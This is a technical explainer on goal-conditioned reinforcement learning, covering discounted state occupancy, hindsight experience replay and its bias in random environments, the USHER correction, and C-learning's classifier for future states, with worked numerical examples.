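# Goal-reaching as prediction of future states in contrastive reinforcement learning

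## Goals, rewards and the states an agent will visit

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. Usually, a human designer writes a reward function, which gives the agent a number after every step, and the agent learns to maximise the total. Contrastive reinforcement learning doesn't need this reward function, though the designer must still supply more than a goal. The agent learns to predict which states of the environment will follow its actions, and when a user specifies a goal state, it takes the action most likely to lead there. The method is called "contrastive" because a neural network is trained to distinguish states that followed an action from states drawn at random. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presented the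 approach under this name, but related ideas date back to the early 1990s.

### States, actions and value

A state describes the situation at one moment. For a robot arm at a table with a cup on it, the state consists of the angles and speeds of the joints and the position of the cup. At each time step the agent picks an action, such as a set of motor commands, and the environment moves to a new state, usually with some randomness. The theory assumes that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. A goal-conditioned policy also takes a goal as input, so one network can handle many goals.

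A reward function r attaches a number to each state, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The Q-function of a policy then gives the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and following the policy from there on:

Q(s, a) = E[ r(s₁) + γ r(s₂) + γ² r(s₃) + … ]

Here s₁ is the state one step later, s₂ is the state after that, and E is the average over everything random. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives at the tenth step contributes 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. In *Predictive representations*, a review that spans machine learning and neuroscience, Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) point out that a Q-function is already a stored prediction. An agent can use it to choose well by picking the action with the highest value, without simulating the future each time. This makes the agent less flexible, because the stored values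 apply to only one reward function.

The Q-function also satisfies the Bellman equation, a recursion in which the value of an action equals the reward at the next state plus γ times the value of the action the policy takes there. Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses this equation to learn from single steps. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate of the current action's value towards the reward just received plus its discounted estimate for the next state.

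### Two ways to reward a goal, and what goes wrong with each

In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto ask whether a single number per step is an adequate notion of a goal. They answer "maybe not", though they find the format surprisingly flexible. They add that a goal should specify what to achieve but not how to achieve it.

An agent that receives a reward only on success may wait a very long time for its first one, so designers often write a shaped reward, which also rewards partial progress, for instance by penalising the distance between a robot's hand and a cup. *Dynamical Distance Learning* (2019) describes such shaping as brittle and dependent on manual insight. It adds that shaping is often impossible when the agent learns from camera images, because the true positions needed to compute a distance are not available. Straight-line distance may also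 have little to do with how many steps the agent needs. If a wall separates the hand from the cup, the hand can be a few centimetres away and still need many steps to get there.

Experts also find it hard to design rewards. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied eight simple sanity checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found that flaws were prevalent and that designing rewards by trial and error was pervasive. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) ran a controlled study that emulated how practitioners work. Experts typically based rewards on how good each state and action was relative to the others, whereas the learning algorithm optimises the sum of rewards over time. This mismatch produced rewards that specified the wrong task.

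A made-up racing game shows how an agent can exploit such a reward. The designer gives 1 point for each checkpoint and 10 points for the finish, where the race ends. A policy that circles back through the same checkpoint every four steps collects a discounted total of 1 + γ⁴ + γ⁸ + …, or about 25 points at γ = 0.99. The best policy therefore never finishes the race, even though each reward looks reasonable on its own.

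The obvious remedy is to give a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. The agent then gains nothing from detours and is free to reach the goal in any way. But in any large environment, an untrained agent almost never reaches the goal, and it can't learn from a long run of zeros.

Designers therefore accept a looser match between the agent's state and the goal. *Leveraging Sequentiality in Reinforcement Learning from a Single Demonstration* (2022) describes the usual arrangement. A goal map keeps only some coordinates of the state, such as the position of a cup but not the speed of the arm, and a success threshold sets how close those coordinates must be to the goal. The designer chooses both, and the right threshold differs from one environment to the next. Many different full states then count as success, and from some of them the agent may be unable to reach the next goal.

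### The distribution over future states

A different starting point is to leave rewards aside and ask where the agent will be. The discounted state occupancy answers this with a probability distribution over future states. Write s_f for a candidate future state and Δ for the number of steps until the agent is there. Then

p(s_f | s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^(Δ−1) P(s_{t+Δ} = s_f | s_t = s, a_t = a), with the sum over Δ = 1, 2, 3, …

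The agent takes action a in state s at time t and then follows its policy. The next state gets weight 1 − γ, the one after it (1 − γ)γ, and so on. At γ = 0.9, the first three weights are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081. The weights add up to 1, so they give a probability distribution over future states. The average look-ahead is 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

Papers index these weights differently. Carvalho and colleagues use the weights given here. In *C-Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020) define the occupancy with γ^Δ starting from Δ = 1, so the weights add up to γ instead of 1, but later in the paper they start from Δ = 0. The 2022 paper on contrastive RL also starts from 0. These differences don't change which action is best, because the versions differ only by a constant factor and a term for the present state, which is the same for every action.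 There is still a good reason to start from the next step. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) notes that starting from 0 puts an infinitely narrow spike on the agent's current state. Without that term, the occupancy is an ordinary function, provided that the environment and policy are random enough to spread the agent out and the data cover the state space.

Computing the sum would take a full model of the environment. Drawing a sample from it takes only a recording of the agent's behaviour and two steps:

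1. Draw a time offset Δ from the geometric distribution, which gives Δ the probability (1 − γ)γ^(Δ−1). This is the same as tossing a coin after every step that comes up heads with probability 1 − γ, and stopping at the first heads.
2. Go to time t in the recording, count Δ steps forward, and read off the state.

If the recording has the agent in state s taking action a at step 100 and the draw gives 7, the sample is the state at step 107. At γ = 0.9, about two draws in three fall within ten steps. In the C-learning paper, Eysenbach and colleagues also describe the result as the distribution of final states if episodes were cut off at random moments. The sample represents only the future states of the policy that made the recording. If a draw runs past the end of the recording, an implementation has to redraw or shorten the offset.

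### When the reward for an exact match is zero everywhere

In a world with a finite number of states, the occupancy and the all-or-nothing reward turn out to be one quantity in two scalings. Let the reward be 1 whenever the agent is in goal state g and 0 otherwise. The average of something that is either 1 or 0 is the probability that it is 1, so the Q-function becomes

Q(s, a) = Σ γ^(Δ−1) P(s_{t+Δ} = g | s, a) = p(g | s, a) / (1 − γ)

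An agent that is certain to reach the goal on the next step and remain there has an occupancy of 1 and, at γ = 0.9, a Q-value of 10. The equality holds only if the episode continues after the agent arrives, so that the agent earns the reward again on every further step at the goal. The C-learning paper states the identity for an episode that ends on arrival, but the Q-function then counts only the first visit, and the two sides are not equal. Carvalho and colleagues show that, for any reward that depends on the state, the Q-value is the average reward over states drawn from the occupancy, divided by 1 − γ. Anyone who knows a policy's occupancy can therefore evaluate that policy under a reward that nobody had considered during training.

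However, the identity fails for continuous quantities such as joint angles and positions. Suppose the arm aims its hand at a point on a line and lands with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1 cm. The chance of landing within 1 mm of the target is about 8 per cent, the chance of landing within 0.1 mm is about 0.8 per cent, and the chance of hitting the exact point is zero. That chance is zero at every future step, so the sum over steps is also zero. In a continuous environment with randomness, the Q-function of the exact-match reward is therefore zero for every policy, state and action, as noted in the C-learning paper. *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference* (2021) likewise observes that the reward itself is almost surely zero.

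This is a worse problem than a rare reward, which makes the right Q-function hard to learn but still lets it rank the actions correctly. Here the right Q-function ranks all actions equal, so no amount of data or exploration would help. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (2021) describes how the problem of rare rewards turns into this one. If an algorithm applies plain TD learning to pairs of states and goals, most pairs have a reward of 0, which makes the updates very noisy in a finite world and causes the method to degenerate in a continuous one.

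The problem goes away if we divide each of the arm's probabilities by the width of the target zone. The two shrink in proportion, so their ratio settles down: 8 per cent over a zone 2 mm wide and 0.8 per cent over a zone 0.2 mm wide both come to about 0.04 per millimetre. That ratio is a probability density. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) does the same with the reward. It gives a reward of 1 inside a small ball around the goal, divides by the share of the training data inside the ball, and lets the radius go to zero. The Q-functions then stay meaningful instead of vanishing. Because the division is by a share of the data rather than a length, the limit measures how much more often the agent will be near the goal than the training data is.

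*Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls densities the only approach that makes sense when there is noise. It also describes a practical advantage in the limit of a perfectly sharp reward, where the learner can treat its current state as the goal and so always has a reward to learn from.

Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1 and changes with the units (0.04 per millimetre is 40 per metre). Neither difference matters to an agent comparing actions for one fixed goal. The 2022 paper on contrastive RL uses rewards in its analysis, defining the reward as (1 − γ) times the density of reaching the goal at the next step. Success thresholds also relate to this density. If the reward is for being within some distance of the goal, its Q-function is the occupancy density integrated over that zone and divided by 1 − γ. (The C-learning paper mistakenly prints the reciprocal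 of this constant.) A designer who sets a threshold gets a usable Q-function but has to decide how close to the goal counts as success.

### A gamble against a sure route

The occupancy of a goal is different from the chance of reaching it, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose an agent has two options. The first takes it to the goal on step 1 with probability 0.5, and otherwise it never arrives. The second always takes it to the goal on step 20. In either case, the agent stays at the goal once it arrives.

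For the gamble, the weights from step 1 onwards add up to 1, and half of that is 0.5, whatever γ is. For the sure route, only the weights from step 20 onwards count, and they add up to γ¹⁹. This is 0.135 at γ = 0.9, so the agent gambles, and 0.826 at γ = 0.99, so it takes the sure route. The preference switches at γ ≈ 0.964, where γ¹⁹ = 0.5.

The goal and the environment are the same in both cases. An agent with γ = 0.9 accepts a fifty per cent risk of never arriving in order to avoid a delay of nineteen steps, and it would do so for any sure route that takes eight steps or more. At γ = 0.99 it prefers the gamble only if the sure route takes 70 steps or more. Whoever sets the discount factor therefore decides how much delay is worth how much risk, which is part of the task, although researchers often treat the factor as a technical setting that keeps sums finite and learning stable. Knox's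 lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* lists discounting as a separate source of misalignment, alongside shaping and trial-and-error design. An agent that predicts states instead of rewards has the same problem, because γ is part of the definition of what it predicts. The example also lets the agent stay at the goal once it arrives, and the occupancy would be much lower if it only passed through.

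### Kaelbling and Dayan in 1993

The commanded goal and the prediction of future states both date from 1993. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) introduced DG-learning, an algorithm for an agent whose goal keeps changing. Her follow-up paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, restates the algorithm for a setting where the user names the goal explicitly and there is "no reinforcement function". The agent learns a table DG(s, a, g), the expected number of steps from state s to goal g if it starts with action a and acts optimally afterwards. The entry is 0 if the agent is already at g. Otherwise it is 1 plus the average, over possible next states, of the smallest entry for any action there.

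Each step from one state to the next gives information about how to reach every goal, so Kaelbling had the agent update the entries for all goals after each step, whichever goal it was pursuing. The agent then learned to reach changing goals with an order of magnitude less data than ordinary Q-learning needed, but the computation per step grew with the number of states. Kaelbling conjectured that the procedure converges but had no proof.

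DG-learning has no discount factor and minimizes the expected number of steps to the goal, so it would choose differently between the gamble and the sure route. The gamble never reaches the goal half the time, which makes its expected number of steps infinite, so DG-learning would always choose the sure route, which takes 20 steps. Minimizing expected steps is therefore a different objective for pursuing a goal, under which no amount of speed makes up for a chance of permanent failure.

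Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed that a learner should treat two states as similar to the extent that the same states tend to follow them. He showed that TD methods can learn a description of states based on this principle, called the successor representation, and illustrated it on a navigation task. For each pair of states, the successor representation records the discounted number of times the agent is expected to visit the second after starting from the first. Carvalho and colleagues explain that multiplying it by 1 − γ turns these visit counts into probabilities, which gives the occupancy.

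Dayan's table depends on the policy, so its entries go out of date as the agent improves. The table also needs a finite list of states. A robot arm with continuous joint angles has infinitely many states, so the learner has to fit a function that gives sensible densities for states it has never visited.

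## Hindsight experience replay and relabelled goals

Kaelbling's agent learned something about every goal from every step, which is impossible when there are infinitely many goals. A learner can instead pick a few goals per step, and the obvious choices are those the agent went on to reach. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into HER, an algorithm for neural networks. The paper illustrates it with a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. A standard algorithm learns little from the miss, although the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

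### How the algorithm works

HER is an addition to an existing off-policy algorithm, meaning one that can learn about a policy from actions that a different policy chose. Q-learning is the standard example. The Q-function takes the goal as an extra input, Q(s, a, g), and the reward is −1 on every step that misses the goal and 0 on every step that meets it. (Using −1 and 0 instead of 0 and 1 lowers every Q-value by the same amount, 1/(1 − γ), as long as the task continues after the agent arrives.) Training repeats five steps:

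1. Draw a goal g and a starting state, and let the agent act towards g, with some random actions mixed in.
2. Store every transition (state, action, next state, goal, reward) in the replay buffer, the store of past experience that supplies the training examples.
3. Copy each transition and replace g with a goal that the agent reached later in the same episode.
4. Recompute the reward of each copy for its new goal.
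5. Draw a random batch of originals and copies and run ordinary Q-learning on it. This moves Q(s, a, g) towards the reward plus γ times the highest Q-value at the next state, for the same goal.

Hindsight experience replay can copy a transition and give it a new goal because the goal influences which actions the agent picks but not how the environment responds. A push that moved a box 10 cm to the left would have done so whatever the agent was aiming for.

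### Flipping bits

Andrychowicz and colleagues use a row of n bits to demonstrate the problem. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has n steps to turn a random starting row into a random target row. With 40 bits there are about 1.1 trillion possible rows, and an episode visits at most 41 of them, so an untrained agent has less than a one in 25 billion chance of hitting the target. Better exploration doesn't help, because no agent could visit more than a tiny fraction of the rows.

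Suppose an agent with a four-bit state starts at 0000, has the target 1111 and ends at 0101. Every reward is −1 under the original goal, so the episode is uninformative. If the goal is changed to 0101, the same episode shows two useful flips and ends in success. A network trained on many such relabelled episodes can learn to flip the bits that differ from the target. This rule works for every target, so the network can reach targets that were not in its training data. In the experiment, a deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network) solved the task only up to 13 bits without HER, but easily solved it up to 50 bits with HER.

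### The robot-arm experiments

In the main experiments, a simulated robot arm with seven joints had to push a box to a spot on a table, hit a puck so that it slid to a spot out of reach, or lift a box to a point in the air. The learning algorithm, DDPG, trains two networks: a critic, which estimates the Q-function, and an actor, the policy, which learns to choose actions with high estimated Q-values. An episode counted as a success if the object ended within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding. These tolerances are fairly generous, since the objects were 5 cm wide and the pushing targets lay in a square with 30 cm sides.

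Across five random seeds, DDPG alone solved none of the tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting rarely seen states produced some progress, but only on the sliding task. With HER, DDPG solved all three tasks almost perfectly. HER also helped when every episode had the same goal, though training on many goals was faster. For the lifting task, half of the training episodes started from a recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. The team later found that this was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table.

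Andrychowicz and colleagues then replaced the all-or-nothing reward with shaped rewards based on the object's distance to the target. Neither DDPG nor DDPG with HER solved any task with any of these rewards. They suggest that this happened because the agent optimises something other than the success condition, and because a penalty for moving the box the wrong way discourages exploration. In some runs, the agent learned not to touch the box. The result is evidence against simple distance rewards but not against shaping in general, because successful shaped rewards for such tasks were usually more elaborate.

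The choice of replacement goals also mattered. The paper compares four strategies:

- "final" uses the state at the end of the episode;
- "future" uses k random states from later in the same episode;
- "episode" uses k random states from anywhere in the episode;
- "random" uses k random states from all of training so far.

Every relabelling strategy except "random" solved pushing and lifting almost perfectly, but only "future" did as well on sliding. "Future" worked best with four or eight relabelled copies of each transition. More copies made it worse, because too few transitions with their original goals remained. Eysenbach and colleagues later called the mix of future and random goals a sensitive hyperparameter, and C-learning offers a way to derive it.

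Finally, the team ran the lifting policy on a physical arm, where it succeeded in two of five trials. The policy had trained on exact positions, but the real robot estimated the box's position from camera images. After retraining with random errors of about 1 cm in the observations, the policy succeeded in all five trials, though five are too few to estimate its success rate reliably.

### What the designer still supplies

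HER removes the need for a shaped reward, but step 4 works only if the algorithm can compute a reward for any goal. In the robot experiments, the designer supplied a goal map that reduces the full state to the object's position, a success threshold around that position, and a reward function that compares the two. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists much the same assumptions: an all-or-nothing reward for each goal, a function from each state to the one goal it achieves, and unrestricted access to the reward function.

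The goal map can also make relabelling useless. If the arm never touches the box, every replacement goal is the box's starting position. The agent then meets that goal on every step whatever it does, so the relabelled copies contain no information about which actions are better. A NIPS reviewer of *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) raised a similar concern about a robot learning to kick a ball into a goal. The reviewer thought the designer would probably have to use HER to guide the robot to the ball first, and worried that the method would rarely apply "without a tremendous amount of task insight". The recorded grasp in the lifting task is one such insight.

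Researchers still use hindsight relabelling, including for goals that aren't positions. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to robot policies that follow written instructions. The method takes a policy's attempts at a task it can't yet do, relabels them with the tasks they did accomplish, and trains on them.

### Dropping the distance threshold

A threshold requires a meaningful distance, which is hard to get from camera images. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) wanted a robot to push a rope into a given shape using only images with depth information. They gave a positive reward only if the new image matched the goal image exactly. Such a match essentially never happens by chance in a continuous world, but relabelling can create one by replacing the goal with the next image, which makes the transition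 a success by definition.

Lin and colleagues relabelled 45 per cent of the training examples in this way. Another 45 per cent received a later image from the same episode as their goal, so that value could spread back to earlier steps, and 10 per cent kept the original goal. Nearly all examples in the last two groups counted as failures, including some where the rope was close enough to the right shape. They accepted these false negatives because false positives do more harm. When they randomly flipped some rewards in a simple reaching task, the agent still learned with many successes marked as failures, but its performance dropped sharply when failures were marked as successes.

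They also filtered out likely false negatives. In their 50-step tasks, the discount factor is 0.98 and the rewards are 1 and −1, so an agent that matches the goal now and stays there has a Q-value of 50. An agent that misses it now can have at most −1 + 0.98 × 50 = 48. The algorithm discards an example labelled as a failure if the network estimates its Q-value to be more than 49.

On three simulated tasks, the method did nearly as well as an agent whose rewards came from the true positions. On the rope task, three alternatives that learned a reward from images all failed, and Lin and colleagues report that the agent exploited states where the learned reward was wrongly high. They ran only two random seeds per experiment. Removing the threshold also helped in a reaching task where the policy received the true positions as input. The agent with a 5 cm threshold stopped improving once it was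 within 5 cm, while the exact-match agent kept getting closer.

Relabelling produces nonzero learned values because it picks the goal after the outcome is known, even though the exact-match Q-function, as shown earlier, is zero everywhere in a continuous world with randomness. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that these learned values can't be expected rewards, and that it is unclear what relabelled Q-learning estimates. Lin and colleagues interpret them as a measure of how many steps the agent needs to reach the goal. They show that training on exact matches delays arrival in the true success zone by at most the number of steps needed to cross that zone. Their argument treats the number of steps as fixed, so it doesn't account for randomness.

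### How luck comes to look like skill

Suppose an agent stands at a ditch and its goal is the far side. If it jumps, it lands on the far side with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls in and stays there. A bridge always takes it across in eight steps. Let the reward be 1 for each step at the goal and γ = 0.9, so that arriving on the next step and staying is worth 10. The jump is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the bridge is worth 0.9⁷ × 10, or about 4.8, so the agent should take the bridge.

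Now suppose the replay buffer contains ten jumps towards the far side, two successful and eight not, and HER makes four copies of each. The two successful jumps produce eight copies with the far side as the goal. The eight falls produce 32 copies with the bottom of the ditch as the goal, which provide no information about reaching the far side. The eight far-side copies and the ten originals give the network 18 examples of jumping with the far side as the goal, and ten of them succeed. The network learns a value of about 5.6, so the agent jumps. Without the originals, every example would be a success, and the estimate would be 10.

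Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove that this can happen in any finite environment by adding an action that moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there. HER overestimates this action for every goal, because relabelling makes it look like a good way to reach whichever state the agent lands in. In their experiments, HER learned to choose it all the time.

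They also prove that HER has no such bias in a deterministic environment where the agent can reach every goal from every starting state. Each action in a given state then has only one possible next state, so knowing what happened later doesn't change that next state's probability. This helps to explain why HER does so well on simulated robot arms, which are nearly deterministic.

The bias affects any strategy that draws goals from what followed the action, such as "final" and "future". It partly affects the "episode" strategy, since some of those goals come from later steps. It also affects Lin and colleagues' next-image labels, which would mark every jump as a success at reaching wherever it ended. Original goals and goals drawn independently of the outcome are unaffected, as are Kaelbling's updates, which cover all goals at once instead of selecting some. The "random" strategy is nearly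 unaffected, but it performed worst on the robot arm. Relabelling is efficient because of the same link between goal and outcome that causes the bias.

### Two corrections

Blier and Ollivier remove this link with an algorithm called δ-DQN, which learns a density over future goals instead of a Q-value. For each transition, it raises the density at the goal the agent just achieved. It then draws an unrelated goal and moves the estimate for that goal towards γ times the best estimate at the next state. Falls into the ditch therefore count as often as they happen. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* derives closely related updates and points out that they need no reward signal.

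δ-DQN learned in the environment with the freeze action, where HER failed. However, it couldn't learn to push a box with the simulated arm, which HER could. Blier and Ollivier give two reasons. The density is very high near the goal and low everywhere else, which is hard for a network to fit. And unrelated goals carry value back to earlier states slowly and with a lot of noise.

*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) keeps the relabelled goals but changes how much each example counts. HER picks g as the replacement goal with probability p(g | s, a) after action a in state s, and with probability p(g | s′) once the next state s′ is known. Relabelling multiplies the apparent probability of moving to s′ by p(g | s′) / p(g | s, a). For a successful jump, this ratio is 1/0.2 = 5, so a jump with a 20 per cent chance of success appears certain to succeed.

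Weights alone can't undo this, because the relabelled copies contain no failed jumps to weight. USHER therefore mixes in a share α of goals drawn independently of the outcome, and gives each example the weight

W = p(g | s, a) / [ α p(g | s, a) + (1 − α) p(g | s′) ]

With α = 0.5, 60 per cent of the jumps in the mixture succeed and each gets a weight of 1/3, while the 40 per cent that fail each get a weight of 2. The weighted shares are 0.2 for success and 0.8 for failure, which are the true probabilities.

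The algorithm has to learn these probabilities, which Schramm and colleagues note are a version of Dayan's successor representation with equal weight on each remaining step of the episode. Both corrections thus make the agent predict a distribution over the states it will reach. USHER's Q-function also takes two goals, one that the policy pursues and one that determines the reward, and relabelling changes only the second.

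USHER matched HER on the deterministic arm tasks and did better on tasks with random outcomes. A simulated robot that threw a ball in unpredictable wind hit its target 75 per cent of the time with USHER and 55 per cent with HER. A simulated car trained with HER ran red lights, while the car trained with USHER waited. In simulation, a wheeled robot whose shortcut was sometimes blocked succeeded nearly every time with USHER and about half the time with HER. The physical robot reached six of ten goals with USHER and four with HER. USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update, and its guarantee assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next.

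## C-learning, a classifier for future states

Schramm and colleagues repair a Q-function by estimating which states the agent will reach. C-learning, which Eysenbach and colleagues introduced two years earlier, uses no Q-function and chooses actions directly from the estimate. It divides goal-reaching into prediction and control, neither of which uses a reward function. The agent predicts the distribution over its future states, then controls that distribution by choosing a policy that makes the commanded state likely.

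### Odds in place of densities

A probability density must integrate to 1 over all possible states, which is hard to enforce on a network's output when a state has dozens of coordinates. Eysenbach and colleagues train a classifier instead, because telling two kinds of example apart is usually easier than estimating a density.

The classifier receives a state s, an action a and a candidate state s_f. Half of the candidates come from the occupancy p(s_f | s, a), so they are states that really followed the action. The other half come from the marginal p(s_f), the distribution of future states over the whole data set, whatever the starting state and action. The output C(s, a, s_f) is the estimated probability that the candidate is a true future state. Bayes' rule gives the best possible output:

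C(s, a, s_f) = p(s_f | s, a) / [ p(s_f | s, a) + p(s_f) ]

Dividing C by 1 − C gives the odds, which equal the ratio of the two densities:

C / (1 − C) = p(s_f | s, a) / p(s_f)

Multiplying the odds by the marginal therefore recovers the occupancy. Suppose a goal has a marginal of 0.3, and two actions give it occupancies of 0.6 and 0.2:

| Action | Occupancy of the goal | Classifier output | Odds | Odds × 0.3 |
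|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.667 | 2 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.667 | 0.2 |

The agent doesn't need the last column to choose between the two actions. The marginal is the same for both, so the action with the higher classifier output also has the higher occupancy. The algorithm needs samples from the marginal but not its density, which would also be hard to estimate.

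An output of 0.667 means that the goal is twice as common after action A as it is in the data overall, not that the agent has a two-in-three chance of reaching it. Outputs for different goals aren't comparable because each is relative to how common that goal is in the data. A rare goal with a marginal of 0.001 can have odds of 10 but an occupancy of only 0.01.

Statisticians have used the same idea since 2010 under the name noise contrastive estimation. *Time-dependent density estimation using binary classifiers* (2025) explains that a classifier that separates data from noise recovers the ratio of their densities. Because the noise density is known, this ratio gives the data density up to a constant. In C-learning, the agent's own experience serves as the noise. Its density is unknown, but that doesn't matter as long as the agent only compares actions for one goal.

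### Training on recorded futures

The simplest version, Monte Carlo C-learning, repeats four steps:

1. Draw a state and the action taken there from a recording.
2. Draw a time offset from the geometric distribution, read off the state that many steps later, and label it 1.
3. Draw a random state from all the recordings and label it 0.
4. Adjust the network to increase log C for the true future state and log(1 − C) for the random one.

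These steps need no reward, success threshold or measure of distance. But step 2 samples the future of the policy that made the recording, and a goal-conditioned agent follows a different policy for each goal. A recording of a robot heading to the door doesn't show where the robot would have gone with the window as its goal. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that the agent therefore can't use experience from one goal to train the classifier for another, and that sharing experience this way is a main attraction of goal-conditioned learning. Recordings also go out of date whenever the policy changes.

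### Predicting where a different policy would go

To use old data for a new policy, Eysenbach and colleagues start from a recursion. Let s′ be the next state and a′ the action that the new policy takes there. Then

p(s_f | s, a) = (1 − γ) P(s′ = s_f | s, a) + γ E[ p(s_f | s′, a′) ]

The future state is the next state with probability 1 − γ, and with probability γ it is a state reached later from there. Any recorded transition supplies the next state, which depends only on the environment and the action already taken. The later states depend on the new policy, for which there are no recorded trajectories.

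Importance sampling gets around this. It draws examples from an available distribution and weights each one by how much more common it is in the wanted distribution. Here the algorithm draws s_f from the marginal and gives it the weight p(s_f | s′, a′) / p(s_f). This ratio is the classifier's own odds at the next step:

w = C(s′, a′, s_f) / [ 1 − C(s′, a′, s_f) ]

The network then maximises the average of

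(1 − γ) log C(s, a, s′) + log[ 1 − C(s, a, s_f) ] + γ w log C(s, a, s_f)

The next state s′ is a positive example with weight 1 − γ. The random state s_f is a negative example with weight 1 and also a positive example with weight γw. The algorithm holds w fixed while it updates the network, as TD learning does with its estimate for the next state. Later methods, including *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (2023) and *Stabilizing Contrastive RL* (2023), build on this objective.

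The same state can be labelled both positive and negative without contradiction because the labels carry weights. With γ = 0.9 and w = 2, the random state's positive label has weight 1.8 and its negative label has weight 1. The best output is therefore 1.8/2.8, or about 0.643, which gives odds of 1.8. These odds are γ times w, the odds one step later, which is how a discounted value passes backwards in TD learning.

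C-learning correctly values the jump across the ditch, which relabelling overvalued. The jump succeeds with probability 0.2, the agent stays wherever it lands, and γ is 0.9. Suppose the far side has a marginal probability of 0.2. An agent already there has an occupancy of 1, so its odds are 1/0.2 = 5. For the jump, the next-state term contributes 0.1 × 0.2/0.2 = 0.1 and the weighted random states contribute 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.9. The odds are therefore 1, and the occupancy is 0.2. The bridge has an occupancy of 0.9⁷, or 0.478, and odds of about 2.4, so the agent takes the bridge. The random states don't depend on how a jump turned out, so the estimate includes failed jumps at their full frequency.

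### Commanding a goal

To choose an action, a goal-conditioned agent only needs the probability of reaching g when g is also its commanded goal. The classifier therefore doesn't need separate inputs for the goal that the policy pursues and the goal whose probability it estimates. Eysenbach and colleagues use the random state s_f for both, so the classifier evaluates s_f as a candidate future state and the policy pursues s_f when it picks a′. The next-state term needs no change, because the probability of the next state depends on the action already taken and not on the goal the policy was pursuing. Every recorded transition can thus train the classifier for any goal.

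The actor then learns to choose actions that maximise log C(s, a, g). Programmers can implement the method by replacing the few lines of a standard actor-critic algorithm that compute the critic's loss. As the agent collects new experience, the marginal shifts, which changes the classifier's correct outputs but not which action is best.

For a finite environment, with the odds stored in a table, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the method converges. On average, each update replaces the odds with

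(1 − γ) P(s′ = g | s, a) / p(g) + γ E[ C(s′, a′, g) / (1 − C(s′, a′, g)) ]

This is a Bellman equation in which the odds take the place of the Q-function, so existing convergence results for Q-learning apply. The classifier converges to the best possible one. An actor that always picks the highest-scoring action improves until it has the highest possible discounted occupancy of the goal. The proof doesn't cover neural networks.

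The equation also contains a reward, which, apart from the factor 1 − γ, is the probability of being at the goal on the next step divided by how common the goal is in the data. The designer doesn't specify this reward, and the algorithm never computes it. Eysenbach and colleagues note that one could estimate it by training a separate classifier to tell next states from random states, then run ordinary Q-learning on the result, but C-learning does both with one network.

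### What relabelled Q-learning gets wrong

With an exact-match reward in a continuous world with randomness, relabelled Q-values can't be expected rewards. Eysenbach and colleagues show that they aren't densities over future states either. If the episode ends when the agent arrives, relabelled Q-values lie between 0 and 1, but a density has no upper limit. For example, any density on a line segment of length ½ averages 2, so it must exceed 1 somewhere.

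This argument is weaker than it looks, because the value of a density depends on the choice of units, and an agent needs only values proportional to the density to compare actions.

A two-state example in the paper's appendix deals with this objection. An agent in a room leaves with probability ½ at each step and never comes back. At γ = 0.9, the room's occupancy, starting from the room, is 0.091. If relabelled Q-learning takes half of its goals from next states and half at random from the two states, the room's value is 0.41 after the values are scaled to add up to 1. With 95 per cent random goals, it is 0.16. Neither matches the true occupancy, so no single scale factor turns such values into the true distribution. These figures correct errors in the paper's printed algebra.

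The error in this example shrinks as the share of random goals rises, and the scaled value approaches the correct 0.091 as the share nears 1. The distortion comes from the next-state goals, which the algorithm picks after the outcome has occurred. But next-state goals are also the only source of positive examples. As they become rarer, all the Q-values shrink towards zero, and the tiny differences between them become hard for a network to fit.

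C-learning fixes the balance by derivation. Let λ be the share of random goals in relabelled Q-learning. The two algorithms then differ as follows:

| | Next state as goal | Random state as goal |
|---|---|---|
| C-learning | weight 1 − γ, target 1 | weight 1 + γw, target γw / (1 + γw) |
| Relabelled Q-learning | share 1 − λ, target 1 | share λ, target γ × value at the next step |

Eysenbach and colleagues draw two hypotheses from this comparison. The first is that Q-learning would underestimate the density of future states, because its targets for random goals are too low. Q-learning discounts the output at the next step, while C-learning discounts the corresponding odds. If that output is 0.667 and γ = 0.9, Q-learning's target is 0.6 and C-learning's is 0.643. Q-learning's target is lower whenever the output is above 0.

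The second hypothesis concerns λ. Q-learning should predict best when its shares match C-learning's weights, that is, when 1 − λ and λ stand in the ratio of 1 − γ to 1 + γw. For a fixed policy, w averages exactly 1 over random states, because it is a ratio of two densities averaged over the one in the denominator. Setting w to 1 gives

λ = (1 + γ) / 2

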